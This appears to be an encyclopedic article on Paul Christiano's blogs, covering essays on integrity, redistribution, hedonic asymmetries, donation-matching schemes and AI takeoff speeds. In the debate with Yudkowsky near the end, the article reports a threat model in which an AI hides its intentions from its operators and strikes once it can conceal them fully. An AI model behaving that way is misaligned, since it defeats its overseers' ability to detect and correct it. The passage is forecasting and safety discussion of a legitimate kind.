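# The Sideways View: Paul Christiano's general-interest blog

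## How the blog began and how it differs from Christiano's other sites

The Sideways View, subtitled "Looking askance at reality", is the personal blog of Paul Christiano, an American researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend. Since 2016 he has written essays there on ethics, institutions, policy, the long-run future and the arrival of advanced AI. He publishes his technical writing on alignment on a separate site, ai-alignment.com. His two older blogs, Ordinary Ideas and Rational Altruist, date back to 2012, and The Sideways View is best understood as a successor to Rational Altruist.

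Christiano started all four sites as a student. He was in the theory group at Berkeley. According to Filan (2021), he received a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. He left in 2021, mainly to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems, as he explained in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread. That year he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. In August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as its executive director, and in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

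### The blogs of 2012

Ordinary Ideas was a place for technical thoughts about AI, judging by its best-known post. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to formulate precisely an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is to specify a procedure for working out what an AI should value, rather than writing those values down directly, and have the AI pursue whatever the procedure would yield. Christiano did not think he had solved "the AI control problem", but he claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first exactly specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. This subject matter makes Ordinary Ideas more a forerunner of the alignment site than of The Sideways View.

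Rational Altruist, subtitled "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder", was mainly about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. In one of its first posts, *Guesswork, feedback, and impact* (2012), Christiano observed that plans often fail because of some unforeseen error in the planner's picture of the world. He advised choosing goals whose achievement one can observe, and keeping the argument that achieving them does good as simple as possible. In *The efficiency of modern philanthropy* (2013), he worried that donors who want approval fund what will look good in hindsight, at the expense of projects whose results are slow or hard to measure. The two posts are in slight tension, since a rule that favours observable goals also counts against such projects.

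The posts on the front page of Rational Altruist are fairly representative of the blog. Christiano had first approached the question of whether to give now or later by comparing interest rates with the returns on good deeds. He came to believe that a stronger reason to save was that the best opportunities donors can identify in a few years will probably be better than the best they can identify today. He thought that speeding up technological progress might be among the most efficient ways to make the world richer, though he admitted he had little quantitative support for this. When people objected that markets already pay for research and development, he replied that their arguments were too weak to rule out spending charitable money on profitable work. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), he argued against campaigns to change society's long-term values because he thought success would not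 be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

Pablo Stafforini, in *Blogs I like*, describes the blog as "In-depth essays about the far future", which fits only some of the posts, though these include the most ambitious ones. Sceptics had told Christiano that nobody can predict the effects of their actions that far ahead. He answered that if there is a good chance people will at some point be able to influence the long run predictably, then anything that adds to their capacity to act when that opportunity comes, such as investing money, already has a predictable, if indirect, long-term effect. An altruist therefore doesn't need to know today what the opportunity will be. Someone who expects no such opportunity, or who expects the savings to end up in the wrong hands, need not accept this conclusion.

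Christiano thought AI might be such an opportunity. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), he wrote that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had only small or unpredictable effects on the present. He thought there was a good chance that AI would change this, so that whoever holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives could shape events for a very long time.

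### "Three impacts of machine intelligence"

That August he took a broader view in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), where he put the chance of human-level AI in his lifetime at more than 1 in 5. In a version on the blogging platform Medium, he put it at more than 1 in 4. Some copies are dated 2013, which cannot be right, because Christiano mentions that the video "Humans Need Not Apply" has been circulating, and it came out in August 2014.

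The first impact is faster growth, by a factor of ten or more, with periods of four years that bring more change than the previous two hundred. Christiano gave three separate reasons for expecting it:

- If a year of human effort makes some technology 50% cheaper, a year of AI effort should eventually do the same. But the AI workers themselves have then become cheaper, so the next halving takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. He called this a stereotyped story and expected diminishing returns to break it, though only far past the human level.
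- Even with technology held fixed, an economy of robots that build robots can grow much faster than a human population reproduces.
- Growth has sped up before. By his figures output took more than 1,500 years to double around ten thousand years ago, about 150 years in the 17th century and about 15 in the 20th. He did not trust the extrapolation as a forecast. He used it against the reaction that fast growth is simply too weird to happen.

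The second impact, which he considered the most robust, is that human wages fall, probably by a lot. Machines and workers may complement each other for a long time, as horses and carriages did, but once a machine does everything as well as a person, there is little reason to pay the person. Most people would then live off what they own or what others give them. He hoped they would still be rich in absolute terms.

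Christiano was less sure of the third change but cared about it most. He argued that human desires are currently almost the only force that pushes the future in a consistent direction, since things like asteroids and tectonic plates have no goals. He saw this as a reason for optimism, because it means the world should end up roughly as people want it. Firms also pursue goals, but a firm such as PepsiCo consists of humans who are legally bound to serve other humans. That check would weaken if humans no longer managed the firm, and an automated PepsiCo could pursue profit for its own sake while still being useful to society. Billions of people would also struggle to supervise the equivalent of trillions of artificial knowledge workers. Christiano expected the first two changes to happen and to be good for people on balance. He thought the third was probably bad and more important in the long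 run, but also the one that regulation or coordination among researchers had the best chance of preventing.

The sharpest exchange about the post was over growth, in the comments of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One reader accepted the economic forecasts but could not reconcile them with bond prices, because investors who expected explosive growth would not lend to the US government for 30 years at low interest. The reply was that investors thought an AI boom unlikely, and that calling the bonds mispriced only restates that the forecast is contrarian. The objector answered that shares also get most of their value from the distant future, so a market that cannot price 30-year cash flows cannot price anything. The response was that company results constantly correct relative share prices, while a 30-year growth forecast gets almost no correction. I think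 the bond argument is decent evidence about what investors believed, but much weaker evidence about what AI will do.

### Certificates of impact

The last post on Rational Altruist, as far as the record goes, is *Certificates of impact*, from 15 November 2014. Christiano proposed a market in good deeds, which would work like this:

1. A person or group does something good and declares itself the owner of a certificate for it. A public statement is enough. There may be only one certificate per deed, though the owner can divide it into shares.
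2. Anyone who takes part treats owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed. Someone who sells a certificate can therefore no longer count the deed as their own.
3. A buyer pays whatever they would have paid to make the deed happen. A funder who would spend $100 on doing some good thing should be just as happy to hand someone else $100 for the full certificate.
4. Certificates can change hands again. Investors might finance a malaria vaccine and take certificates in return, much as they would take a share of profits. If the vaccine works, a philanthropist who cares about malaria buys the certificates from them, with the benefit of hindsight.

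If nobody trades, the scheme reduces to ordinary altruism, in which everyone does what good they can. It also includes familiar arrangements as special cases, since a grant is a purchase in advance and a prize is a purchase afterwards. Christiano liked that the scheme moves the risk of judging untested projects to people willing to bet on them, and that a team has to state openly how much each member was responsible for.

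He also described a drawback. In equilibrium, every certificate for a given kind of good sells for about the cost of producing one more unit of it. Suppose that funders of cosmology join the scheme, and that some physicists in a neighbouring field already produce cosmology as a by-product of their work. They can sell certificates for it at the full price, so the funders pay for something that would have happened anyway. Early adopters would suffer most from this. Christiano guessed that many cheap good deeds go undone for lack of reward, and that getting them done matters more than the overpayment. He offered no data for this guess and did not discuss how to start such a market.

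The following year he tried it on a small scale. He and Katja Grace, a researcher and fellow blogger, launched The Impact Purchase, an offer to buy certificates. In *Certificates of impact*, Christiano and Grace (2015) told sellers to set their price by asking how much money they would need to do something else equally good. This rule follows from the second step above, since a seller gives up the good deed and has to be able to replace it.

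### AI Control

The first securely dated post on The Sideways View appeared nearly two years after Rational Altruist ended. In between, Christiano was writing about alignment on a Medium blog called AI Control. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a page he last edited in February 2016, describes the blog's aim as "Speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The page has forty-one posts under it, including "Abstract approval-direction".

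These pieces are for people already working on the problem. In *Indirect decision theory*, for example, Christiano considered whether researchers need to settle decision theory, the theory of how an agent should choose, before they build capable AI, or can leave that to the AI. He found some reason to study decision theory now, but a weaker one than supporters of such work often assume.

"Control" in the blog's name meant roughly what "alignment" means today, as it did in the 2012 post on Ordinary Ideas. Researchers now mostly use "AI control" for safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is working against its developers. That is close to the opposite starting point, so the old posts will confuse readers who assume the new meaning. The blog had taken the name and address ai-alignment.com by the summer of 2019 at the latest.

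### The Sideways View from 2016

Christiano seems to have published no launch notice or statement of purpose for The Sideways View. Copies and catalogues of his posts include neither, so the blog's start date and purpose have to be inferred.

The earliest post with an exact date is *The best kind of discrimination*, from 3 November 2016. In it, Christiano argued that people would be better off with more, and more efficient, price discrimination (charging different customers different prices for the same thing), and sketched a scheme by which the US tax authority could help. *Repledge++*, a plan for cancelling out donations to rival political candidates and sending the money to charity, is also from 2016 and may be slightly older. *Integrity for consequentialists*, from 14 November, discusses how someone who judges actions only by their consequences can still keep promises.

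All three could have appeared on Rational Altruist. Repledge++ especially resembles the certificates, since both are invented institutions for getting more good out of money that people already spend. The new blog dropped the altruistic framing. A blog by a "would-be do-gooder" needs some altruistic point to each post, and a tax scheme for better price discrimination does not obviously have one. Readers have still treated the two blogs as a single body of work. Richard Ngo's *EA reading list* of 2020 mixes sixteen posts from both without marking which blog each came from, including "Astronomical waste", "Less costly signalling" and "Eight unusual science fiction plots".

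The contrast with Christiano's alignment site is much clearer. His home page links separately to "my writing about alignment" and "my blog". Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message for future civilisations*, an episode of the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, introduced him as the writer of two blogs, ai-alignment.com for his alignment research and The Sideways View for many other subjects. The episode's topics included divestment, creatine supplements and stuffy conference rooms. The *List of Blogs* on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI where much early debate about AI risk took place, also separates the two sites. Sapphire Alysa Star and other editors put AI Control under "AI Risk" and The Sideways View under "Applied Rationality". The list, which had its last large update in May 2017, marks Rational Altruist as ended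 in November 2014 and Ordinary Ideas as inactive since November 2016. The first dated posts on The Sideways View are from that same month, which may be a coincidence.

| Site | Years | Purpose | Typical post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Ideas | 2012 to 2016, with one post in the last year | Technical ideas about AI | "A formalization of indirect normativity" |
| Rational Altruist | 2012 to 2014 | How to do the most good | "Certificates of impact" |
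| AI Control, later ai-alignment.com | Running by February 2016 | Design of safe, efficient AI systems | "Indirect decision theory" |
| The Sideways View | From 2016 | Everything else | "Integrity for consequentialists" |

The Sideways View also includes a good deal about AI. Christiano used it to publish "Takeoff speeds", his 2018 essay on how abruptly AI will transform the world, although the essay has probably mattered more to alignment researchers than most of what he wrote for them. He seems to have used the alignment site for posts on how to build a system that does what its users intend, and the general blog for posts on what AI will do to the economy, a subject he had covered on Rational Altruist in 2014.

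## Posts on ethics, institutions and policy

Much of Christiano's writing outside AI is about situations where people could do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. His examples include personal conduct, taxation and election spending. "Hedonic asymmetries", which is about pleasure and pain, is the main exception among the posts below.

### Integrity for consequentialists

A consequentialist seems to have no reason to keep a promise once breaking it would do slightly more good, which makes the promise worth little. In "Integrity for consequentialists" (2016), Christiano follows the usual procedure of imagining the consequences of each option and choosing the best, except that he pretends choosing an option causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

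When Christiano considers breaking a promise, he weighs the ordinary good and bad effects, then adds the effects of the other person having known all along that he would break it in these circumstances. Those added effects are often very bad, because he usually makes a promise so that someone will believe it. He treats secrets the same way, since a friend who knew he would pass one on would not have told him. This imagined effect runs backwards in time, because the friend has already told him. Christiano therefore decides as though he did not yet know whether the friend would confide in him.

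The rule gives a reason not to break a promise, but other reasons can outweigh it. Christiano wrote that he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. He was also prepared to retaliate, even to his own detriment, against people who wronged him because they expected to get away with it. Six years later he still broadly endorsed the post but had become more hesitant about retaliation.

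Christiano defends making choices as if they changed what other people already believe, even though they don't. He argues that people's expectations of him come from his past behaviour, his reputation, the behaviour of similar people, their judgement of his character, and their reasoning about what he will do. Each of these gives him some reason to behave well, and together they account for the whole expectation, so the pretence should lead to about the same decision as weighing them one by one. Part of the argument depends on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its situation. Anyone who counts only the effects that an act causes will find the argument weaker.

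The case for behaving well is hardest to make when nobody will find out. Christiano compared a 50% chance that Alice notices Bob behaving badly with a 5% chance. If she draws a conclusion ten times as strong in the rarer case, the expected damage to Bob is the same, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10. He thought something like this was realistic, because deterring an offence that people rarely detect takes a heavier penalty, Alice gives each observation more weight when she has fewer of them, and people find secret cheating especially revealing. The case for behaving well would then stay nearly constant until the chance of discovery gets very close to zero. He had no measurements, though, and the argument depends heavily on the factor of ten. With a factor of three, Bob would have much more reason to cheat when he was unlikely to be caught.

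Ben Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, objected that the rule explains why someone keeps their word but gives them no character of their own. Taken literally, he argued, it tells a person hiding Anne Frank's family in the attic to weigh the harm that would follow if the Nazis knew. Christiano had replied that you need not imagine the neighbours learning that you are a dissident, only that you would act subversively if you were one. Hoffman answered that even this is dangerous to reveal under such a regime, because conformist groups punish people for having principles at all, including people who happen to agree with them. A sufficiently violent gang could therefore make the rule recommend surrender.

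This criticism seems right about the rule as Christiano first stated it. His exception for questions that he cannot safely refuse to answer would cover lying to the soldiers at the door, but it doesn't explain why one should hide the family. A defender could say that the pretence is only a shortcut, justified where other people really can predict you and you want them to, but then the rule is no longer simple. Hoffman suggested a similar limit, distinguishing the cooperative parts of a relationship, where people are trying to reveal information, from the adversarial parts, where they are trying to conceal it.

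A later essay, *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, compares two excellent surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew finds murdering a patient unthinkable. Bob would never do it either, because he judges the risk of discovery too great. Most people would rather have Andrew operate, since Bob could kill a patient if he made a mistake in his reasoning or met a case where the risk really was negligible. Bob would therefore attract more patients if he could make himself like Andrew. The essay raises the same worry about Christiano's kind of integrity, because someone who values integrity only as a means may later find an argument for dropping it.

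But Bob isn't following Christiano's rule, which would require him to imagine that every patient knows he is a surgeon who kills when it is safe. The real chance of discovery would then hardly matter. He might still abandon the rule itself, and a firm constraint helps with that only if he can't undo it and other people can tell. Readers pointed out that the essay says little about how to make a constraint irreversible or how to let others verify it. One suggested that real anger at a lie may be hard to fake. Christiano's own objection to inviolable rules was that the people he knew who took promises most seriously hardly ever made any.

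### Moral public goods

In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagined a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their welfare, and an extra coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble.

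1. A noble who gives away one coin on his own produces 10,000 times as much welfare as he loses. But he cares about any single peasant only a millionth as much as about himself, so by his own values he gets back 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 of what the coin was worth to him. He keeps it.
2. A tax of one coin on every noble costs him the same single coin and sends the peasants a thousand. He gets back 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 times his cost. He votes for it.

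Christiano called redistribution in such a case a moral public good, something that many people value for moral reasons but that each will underfund when paying alone. Both nobles and peasants prefer to have the tax, which he considered about the strongest possible argument for a policy.

Each further coin transferred does less good as the incomes converge. Christiano wrote that the nobles would prefer a 90% income tax, shared out equally, to no tax. They would, but only slightly, because a noble's income falls to about a tenth and a peasant's rises about tenfold, and on a logarithmic scale the two changes nearly cancel. The nobles' preferred rate is about 45%, which leaves the two groups with equal total incomes. This fits Christiano's conclusion that the argument supports rates of around 50%, give or take a lot, and not 99%.

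The example assumes that every noble is equally altruistic, that nobles ignore one another's losses, and that nobody works less or hides income because of the tax. It also gives the nobles about 90% of all income, which Christiano later agreed was the odd thing about it. The result depends on the numbers. If a coin were worth only 100 times as much to a peasant, the tax would return 1,000 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 and the nobles would oppose it. In reply to a reader who noticed this, Christiano offered a version closer to the modern world, with a billion rich people and a billion poor. Each rich person cares about themselves five times as much as about all the poor together, and money is worth 100 times as much to the poor. If every rich person gives a dollar, each of them gets a benefit worth 20 times what they pay, though a lone donation is still nearly worthless to the giver.

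He drew several lessons from this. He became more favourable to states paying directly for things like science, conservation and the prevention of human extinction, where he had previously leaned towards giving people cash. He rejected the claim in David Friedman's libertarian book *The Machinery of Freedom* that if nearly everyone wants to feed the hungry, private charity will do it. He also thought consequentialism describes ordinary altruism badly. If people who give little were consequentialists, they would have to either care about themselves more than ten million times as much as about a stranger, or be willing to give up their whole future to slightly improve everyone else's lives, and neither seems true of anyone. He suggested that people give to end poverty much as they contribute to a local park.

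The best objection in the comments was that if voters really saw the relief of world poverty as a shared project, countries would negotiate over it as they do over pollution and arms, yet there is no binding treaty on aid. Christiano pointed to the international target of 0.7% of national income for aid and argued that such coordination is weak on most subjects. He also conceded that Americans don't want to spend very much on aid. This concession matters because the United States produces over a fifth of world output and could do a great deal without a treaty. The argument shows only that people could be stingy alone and generous together, and the aid figures give little reason to think they are.

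Forethought, a research organisation, took up the idea in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). It traces the reasoning to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did. Forethought also notes that the libertarian Christiano argues against is Friedman's son.

The article is about a very rich future after AI has far surpassed people. In its main model, people can spend money on basic needs, on private projects such as simulations of themselves, or on a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Each person values a dollar of the shared good at only one five-billionth of a dollar spent on their own projects. Forethought compares three ways of dividing $100 trillion:

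| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When all ten billion people act together, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of the shared good. Each person values that twice as much as the private dollar, so they stop funding private projects entirely. Forethought concludes that power should be widely spread, but under a government that can still tax.

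The article examines whether people could manage this without taxes, through contracts that take effect only if 90% of people sign. Among 100 million people who each value the shared good 0.1% as much as their own projects, such a contract succeeds 99% of the time. At 0.001% it almost never succeeds, because each person hopes the others will pay, even though every signatory would gain $900 worth of value for each dollar. Christiano (2017) had already proposed another voluntary mechanism in *10,000-Way donation matching*. Prospective donors, split at random into two groups, state what they would pledge at various matching targets, and the mechanism uses their answers to look for the target that would raise the most.

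Forethought's conclusion depends heavily on people's preferences. People today rargive a larger share of their income after learning that charities do more good than they had thought. If they set aside a fixed share for good causes, making those causes ten billion times cheaper does not change how much they spend. Forethought acknowledges this, and also that people might coordinate on something worthless or cruel. Giving a fixed share is a serious problem for Christiano's version too, since his nobles support the tax only because they respond to how much good each coin does.

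### Hedonic asymmetries

It seems much easier to imagine a terrible life than an equally wonderful one. People get bored, dislike the idea of joy without variety, and want their happiness to be about something real, but nothing similar limits agony. *Hedonic asymmetries* (Christiano, 2020) offers an evolutionary explanation that starts from the problem of training an artificial agent by reward and penalty.

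If a designer mistakenly penalises an agent for something harmless, the agent avoids that thing and loses little, as long as such mistakes are rare. But if the designer mistakenly rewards something useless or harmful, the agent will seek it out again and again, so a single loophole can ruin the agent even if loopholes were rare at the start.

Animals are in the agent's position. Any animal that found an easy source of bliss and stayed with it left fewer descendants, so natural selection has closed such loopholes for as long as there have been animals with feelings. Boredom and a distaste for meaningless pleasure are general-purpose ways of closing them. Animals don't go looking for loopholes that lead to pain, so there was little selection pressure to limit how bad experiences can get in unusual conditions.

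Christiano found this fairly hopeful. If the difficulty comes from barriers that only had to stop our ancestors, wiser people should be able to get past them, and intuitions about how good life can be are probably too pessimistic. He admitted that evolution might have produced a barrier that nobody can get past, but thought this unlikely.

One reader of *Hedonic asymmetries* tested the step about errors by reversing it, so that undeserved penalties were the catastrophe. Another replied that which error is worse depends on the environment. If there are many small successes and a few enormous ones, an overly pessimistic agent also loses a lot, because it misses the enormous ones. A third pointed out that people spend a great deal of time on art and television that does nothing for their reproduction, so selection has plainly not blocked every such pleasure. This may help Christiano, since it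 suggests that the barriers are imperfect.

His explanation is about extremes and doesn't imply that animals suffer more than they enjoy. *Why would evolution favor more bad?* finds no good evolutionary reason to expect bad feelings to dominate.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* defends giving priority to reducing suffering against the general argument that evolution has skewed our intuitions. It answers a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman and does not discuss Christiano, but most of it applies to him. It questions whether pleasure and pain share a common scale, then argues that even if the best pleasure were as intense as the worst pain, it would not follow that the two are morally equal, because torture harms somebody while the absence of a happiness that nobody needs does not. It adds that if enough pleasure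 could outweigh suffering, it would in theory be right to torture some beings for the enjoyment of others.

Tomasik (2015) draws the same distinction in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* He argues that preventing extreme suffering takes moral priority, but rejects the claim that such suffering is inherently stronger than extreme happiness. A person could therefore accept everything Christiano wrote about evolution and still refuse to accept torture in exchange for bliss. Christiano's post is about whether people can create very good experiences, and leaves open what those experiences could compensate for.

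Another argument from the Center for Reducing Suffering does bear on Christiano's optimism. If the future is highly competitive, intense suffering may remain a useful motivator, as it apparently was in the past. His optimism depends on people outsmarting evolution, but selection would still be at work in such a future.

### Repledge++

Campaign donations are the clearest example of waste in these posts, because equal donations to rival candidates largely cancel out and the money could go to charity instead.

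Neyman's *Getting money out of politics and into charity* gives an example in which Democratic donors pledge $10 million to a central platform and Republican donors pledge $8 million. The platform sends $8 million from each side to charity and the remaining $2 million to the Democrat, who keeps the same $2 million lead. The plan goes back to Repledge, which Eric Zolt and Jonathan DiBenedetto tried to launch for the 2012 election. Cohen (2012) reported that lawyers at the Federal Election Commission worried Repledge might serve as "an elaborate fundraising device" for the campaigns. The commission ruled it legal, but Repledge never got past testing, and Zolt later warned that the parties would probably sue anyone who tried again.

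Christiano added the two plus signs in 2016. He was concerned that a dollar may be worth more to one candidate than to the other, which would make an even swap a bad deal for one side. He proposed a fund that would offset some of the unmatched contributions, so that donors on both sides would have a reason to join.

He also identified the main way to cheat. A Democrat who was going to give $100 to charity anyway could pledge it to her candidate instead, expecting a match. Her $100 would still go to charity, and so would a Republican's $100 that would otherwise have gone to the Republican campaign. The Democratic candidate would lose nothing. If people in either party suspect the other side of doing this, they have little reason to take part.

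Neyman considered sending only half of any matched money to charity and the rest to the candidates. The cheat's $100 then produces $100 for charity, half from her own pledge and half from her opponent's, which is what she could have given directly. That removes the temptation for someone with no interest in politics. But this Democrat still benefits, because her candidate also gains $50 and the Republican loses $50. The fix also halves the good the scheme does. By *Status update: Getting money out of politics and into charity* (2021), Neyman doubted that it was worth it and thought giving the candidates a token share of about 5% might be enough to discourage the most blatant cases.

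He and a partner tried Repledge++ informally on a small scale, but their own platform, Pact, eventually failed. The idea has since reappeared. *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project* describes a later platform with one pool for each American party, and *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations to GiveWell* presents DuelGood, which does the same for opposing causes such as Planned Parenthood and Focus on the Family. A reader told DuelGood's founders about the cheating problem almost immediately.

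### Other posts

Outside AI, Christiano also wrote about policy in "Policy potpourri" and in a post on the surveillance of things rather than people. He reviewed *The Elephant in the Brain*, a book about hidden motives, and wrote about honest organisations. His posts on the long-run future discuss SETI (the search for signals from alien civilisations) and leaving messages for future civilisations on Earth. He also wrote "Eight unusual science fiction plots".

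"If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves" returns to integrity. Christiano imagines that he is due to meet a friend at noon and sets out ten minutes late. If he says he will arrive at 12:05 and turns up at 12:10, the friend blames five minutes on him and five on bad luck. If he says 12:10, the friend blames him for all ten. He won't knowingly lie to a friend, so he has an incentive to believe he will arrive at 12:05. Hoffman replied that he used to make this mistake but had largely trained himself out of it by picturing the journey without trying to be on time. He now often arrives earlier than he says he will, which he thought should be impossible if Christiano were right. His experience shows that the bias isn't inevitable, but the incentive can exist even if some people don't give in to it.

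## Posts on AI and the speed of its arrival

Christiano's main forecast about AI on The Sideways View is *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), published on 24 February 2018. Takeoff here means the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it.

People had been arguing about this for at least ten years. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI. Hanson expected change over decades, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected a jump to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a few hours to a few years. The blogger Scott Alexander followed that debate and described its sequel in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He sees Christiano as Hanson's successor, though a less certain one, since Christiano put the chance of a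 fast takeoff at about one in three.

### The doubling test

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Doubling in eight years takes annual growth of about 9%, in four years 19%, in two years 41% and in one year 100%. The world economy now grows roughly 3% a year. In a fast takeoff, as Christiano described it, growth would go from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

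Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a fast takeoff, 2038 looks much like today, whereas in a slow takeoff weaker AI has already remade the economy by then. He thought people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one mostly agreed about the world after superintelligence and disagreed about the years before it. In a slow takeoff, governments can see that something enormous is happening, and researchers can test safety methods on AI that is powerful but not yet overwhelming, while in a fast takeoff those methods have to be ready in advance.

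As readers told Christiano, "slow" is a confusing word for a process that might last only a few years. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used it for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and called those lasting months or years "moderate". Tom Davidson, who built a model of a gradual takeoff, also considers "slow" a misnomer. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander reports that the model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is also continuous.

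### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's central argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world. It would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the more intelligent AI would.

If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because of the absurd profits to be made in those six months. This assumes that investors can see what is coming and that half the money buys something nearly as useful.

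Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but have had very little effect on the planet, while humans have built cities across it. A small change to a mind can apparently have a very large effect, so perhaps the same will happen with AI.

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. They may be bad at these things simply because nothing was pushing them to be good, so a simple change could make a huge difference. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along and will take such easy gains as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales rise sharply when it finally opens one, but a company that cares about profit would have done so years earlier.

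One reader pressed the point by comparing ordinary people with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size. Christiano thought his answer still applied but was weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

He also asked for historical examples of a "secret sauce", a single insight that suddenly makes a technology work. Another reader suggested algorithms that move a problem into an easier class, so that a computer solves typical cases a hundred times faster. Christiano said he knew of no such algorithm that had mattered much economically, but that his view would probably change a lot if such jumps were common.

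Christiano expected an intelligence explosion. He wrote that people will use powerful AI to build better AI, and that this will lead to runaway growth. But he thought AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it, so the explosion would build up over several rounds. He saw it as a further step in hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. His post "Hyperbolic growth" covers this subject.

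*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that a model that predicts hyperbolic growth may no longer do so if its key parameter is estimated from more recent data. The model also probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. These problems weaken the historical case for expecting explosive growth, but Christiano's claim that worse versions come first does not depend on it.

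### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section in an online chat on 14 September 2021, and Christiano joined him afterwards. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), came out on 22 November.

Yudkowsky called it disingenuous for Christiano to say that a slow takeoff brings change sooner. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so their forecasts, measured from 2021, put AI's large effects later too. He seems right about this, since Christiano's claim holds only if both sides assume the same date for superintelligence.

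He objected mainly to the second step of the central argument, arguing that a technology can contain 95% of the ideas in its successor and have much less than 10% of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the one that worked. A small gain in ability could also suddenly change an AI's behaviour, because an AI has reason to do nothing while it can hide only 95% of its intentions from its operators, and reason to strike once it can hide all of them.

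Yudkowsky also did not accept Christiano's answer about chimpanzees. Evolution selected early humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky took this as proof that a modest change to a mind can produce a vast range of new abilities at once, whatever the change was selected for. Christiano had given a reason why AI might not develop in the same way, but Yudkowsky complained that Christiano then went back to assuming smooth progress without showing why AI should follow that particular curve.

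Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 others but keeps growing if it sets off 1.001. Mediocre self-improvement might therefore come only a month, or an hour, before great self-improvement. Alexander doubted the comparison. He argued that even weak AI can save researchers some time, so the human labour needed for each advance could shrink gradually to almost nothing, and the last step to zero would make little difference.

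Christiano gave a similar account in the conversation, in which AI at some point makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast and further doublings come sooner and sooner. This resembles his 2014 story of AI workers who make themselves cheaper. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was progressing at about their pace, with its impact doubling in about a year, and saw no reason for this to happen only once its impact could double in seconds. If some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would already have done so in a month.

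Much of the disagreement was about money. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden advance was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a field moves from lone programmers to a large laboratory. He expected trillions of dollars to be invested in AI by the time it was close to transforming the world, which would leave few cheap improvements for a newcomer to find. He admitted that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

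Yudkowsky answered that investors often miss what matters. People spent plenty on transport before the Wright brothers and on weapons before the atomic bomb, but very little of that money went to the approach that worked. The decisive AI could likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a rich industry. This is a better objection than the one about chimpanzees, because it doesn't depend on minds being special. Christiano's argument depends on somebody funding the slightly worse version, and heavy spending on AI in general doesn't guarantee that.

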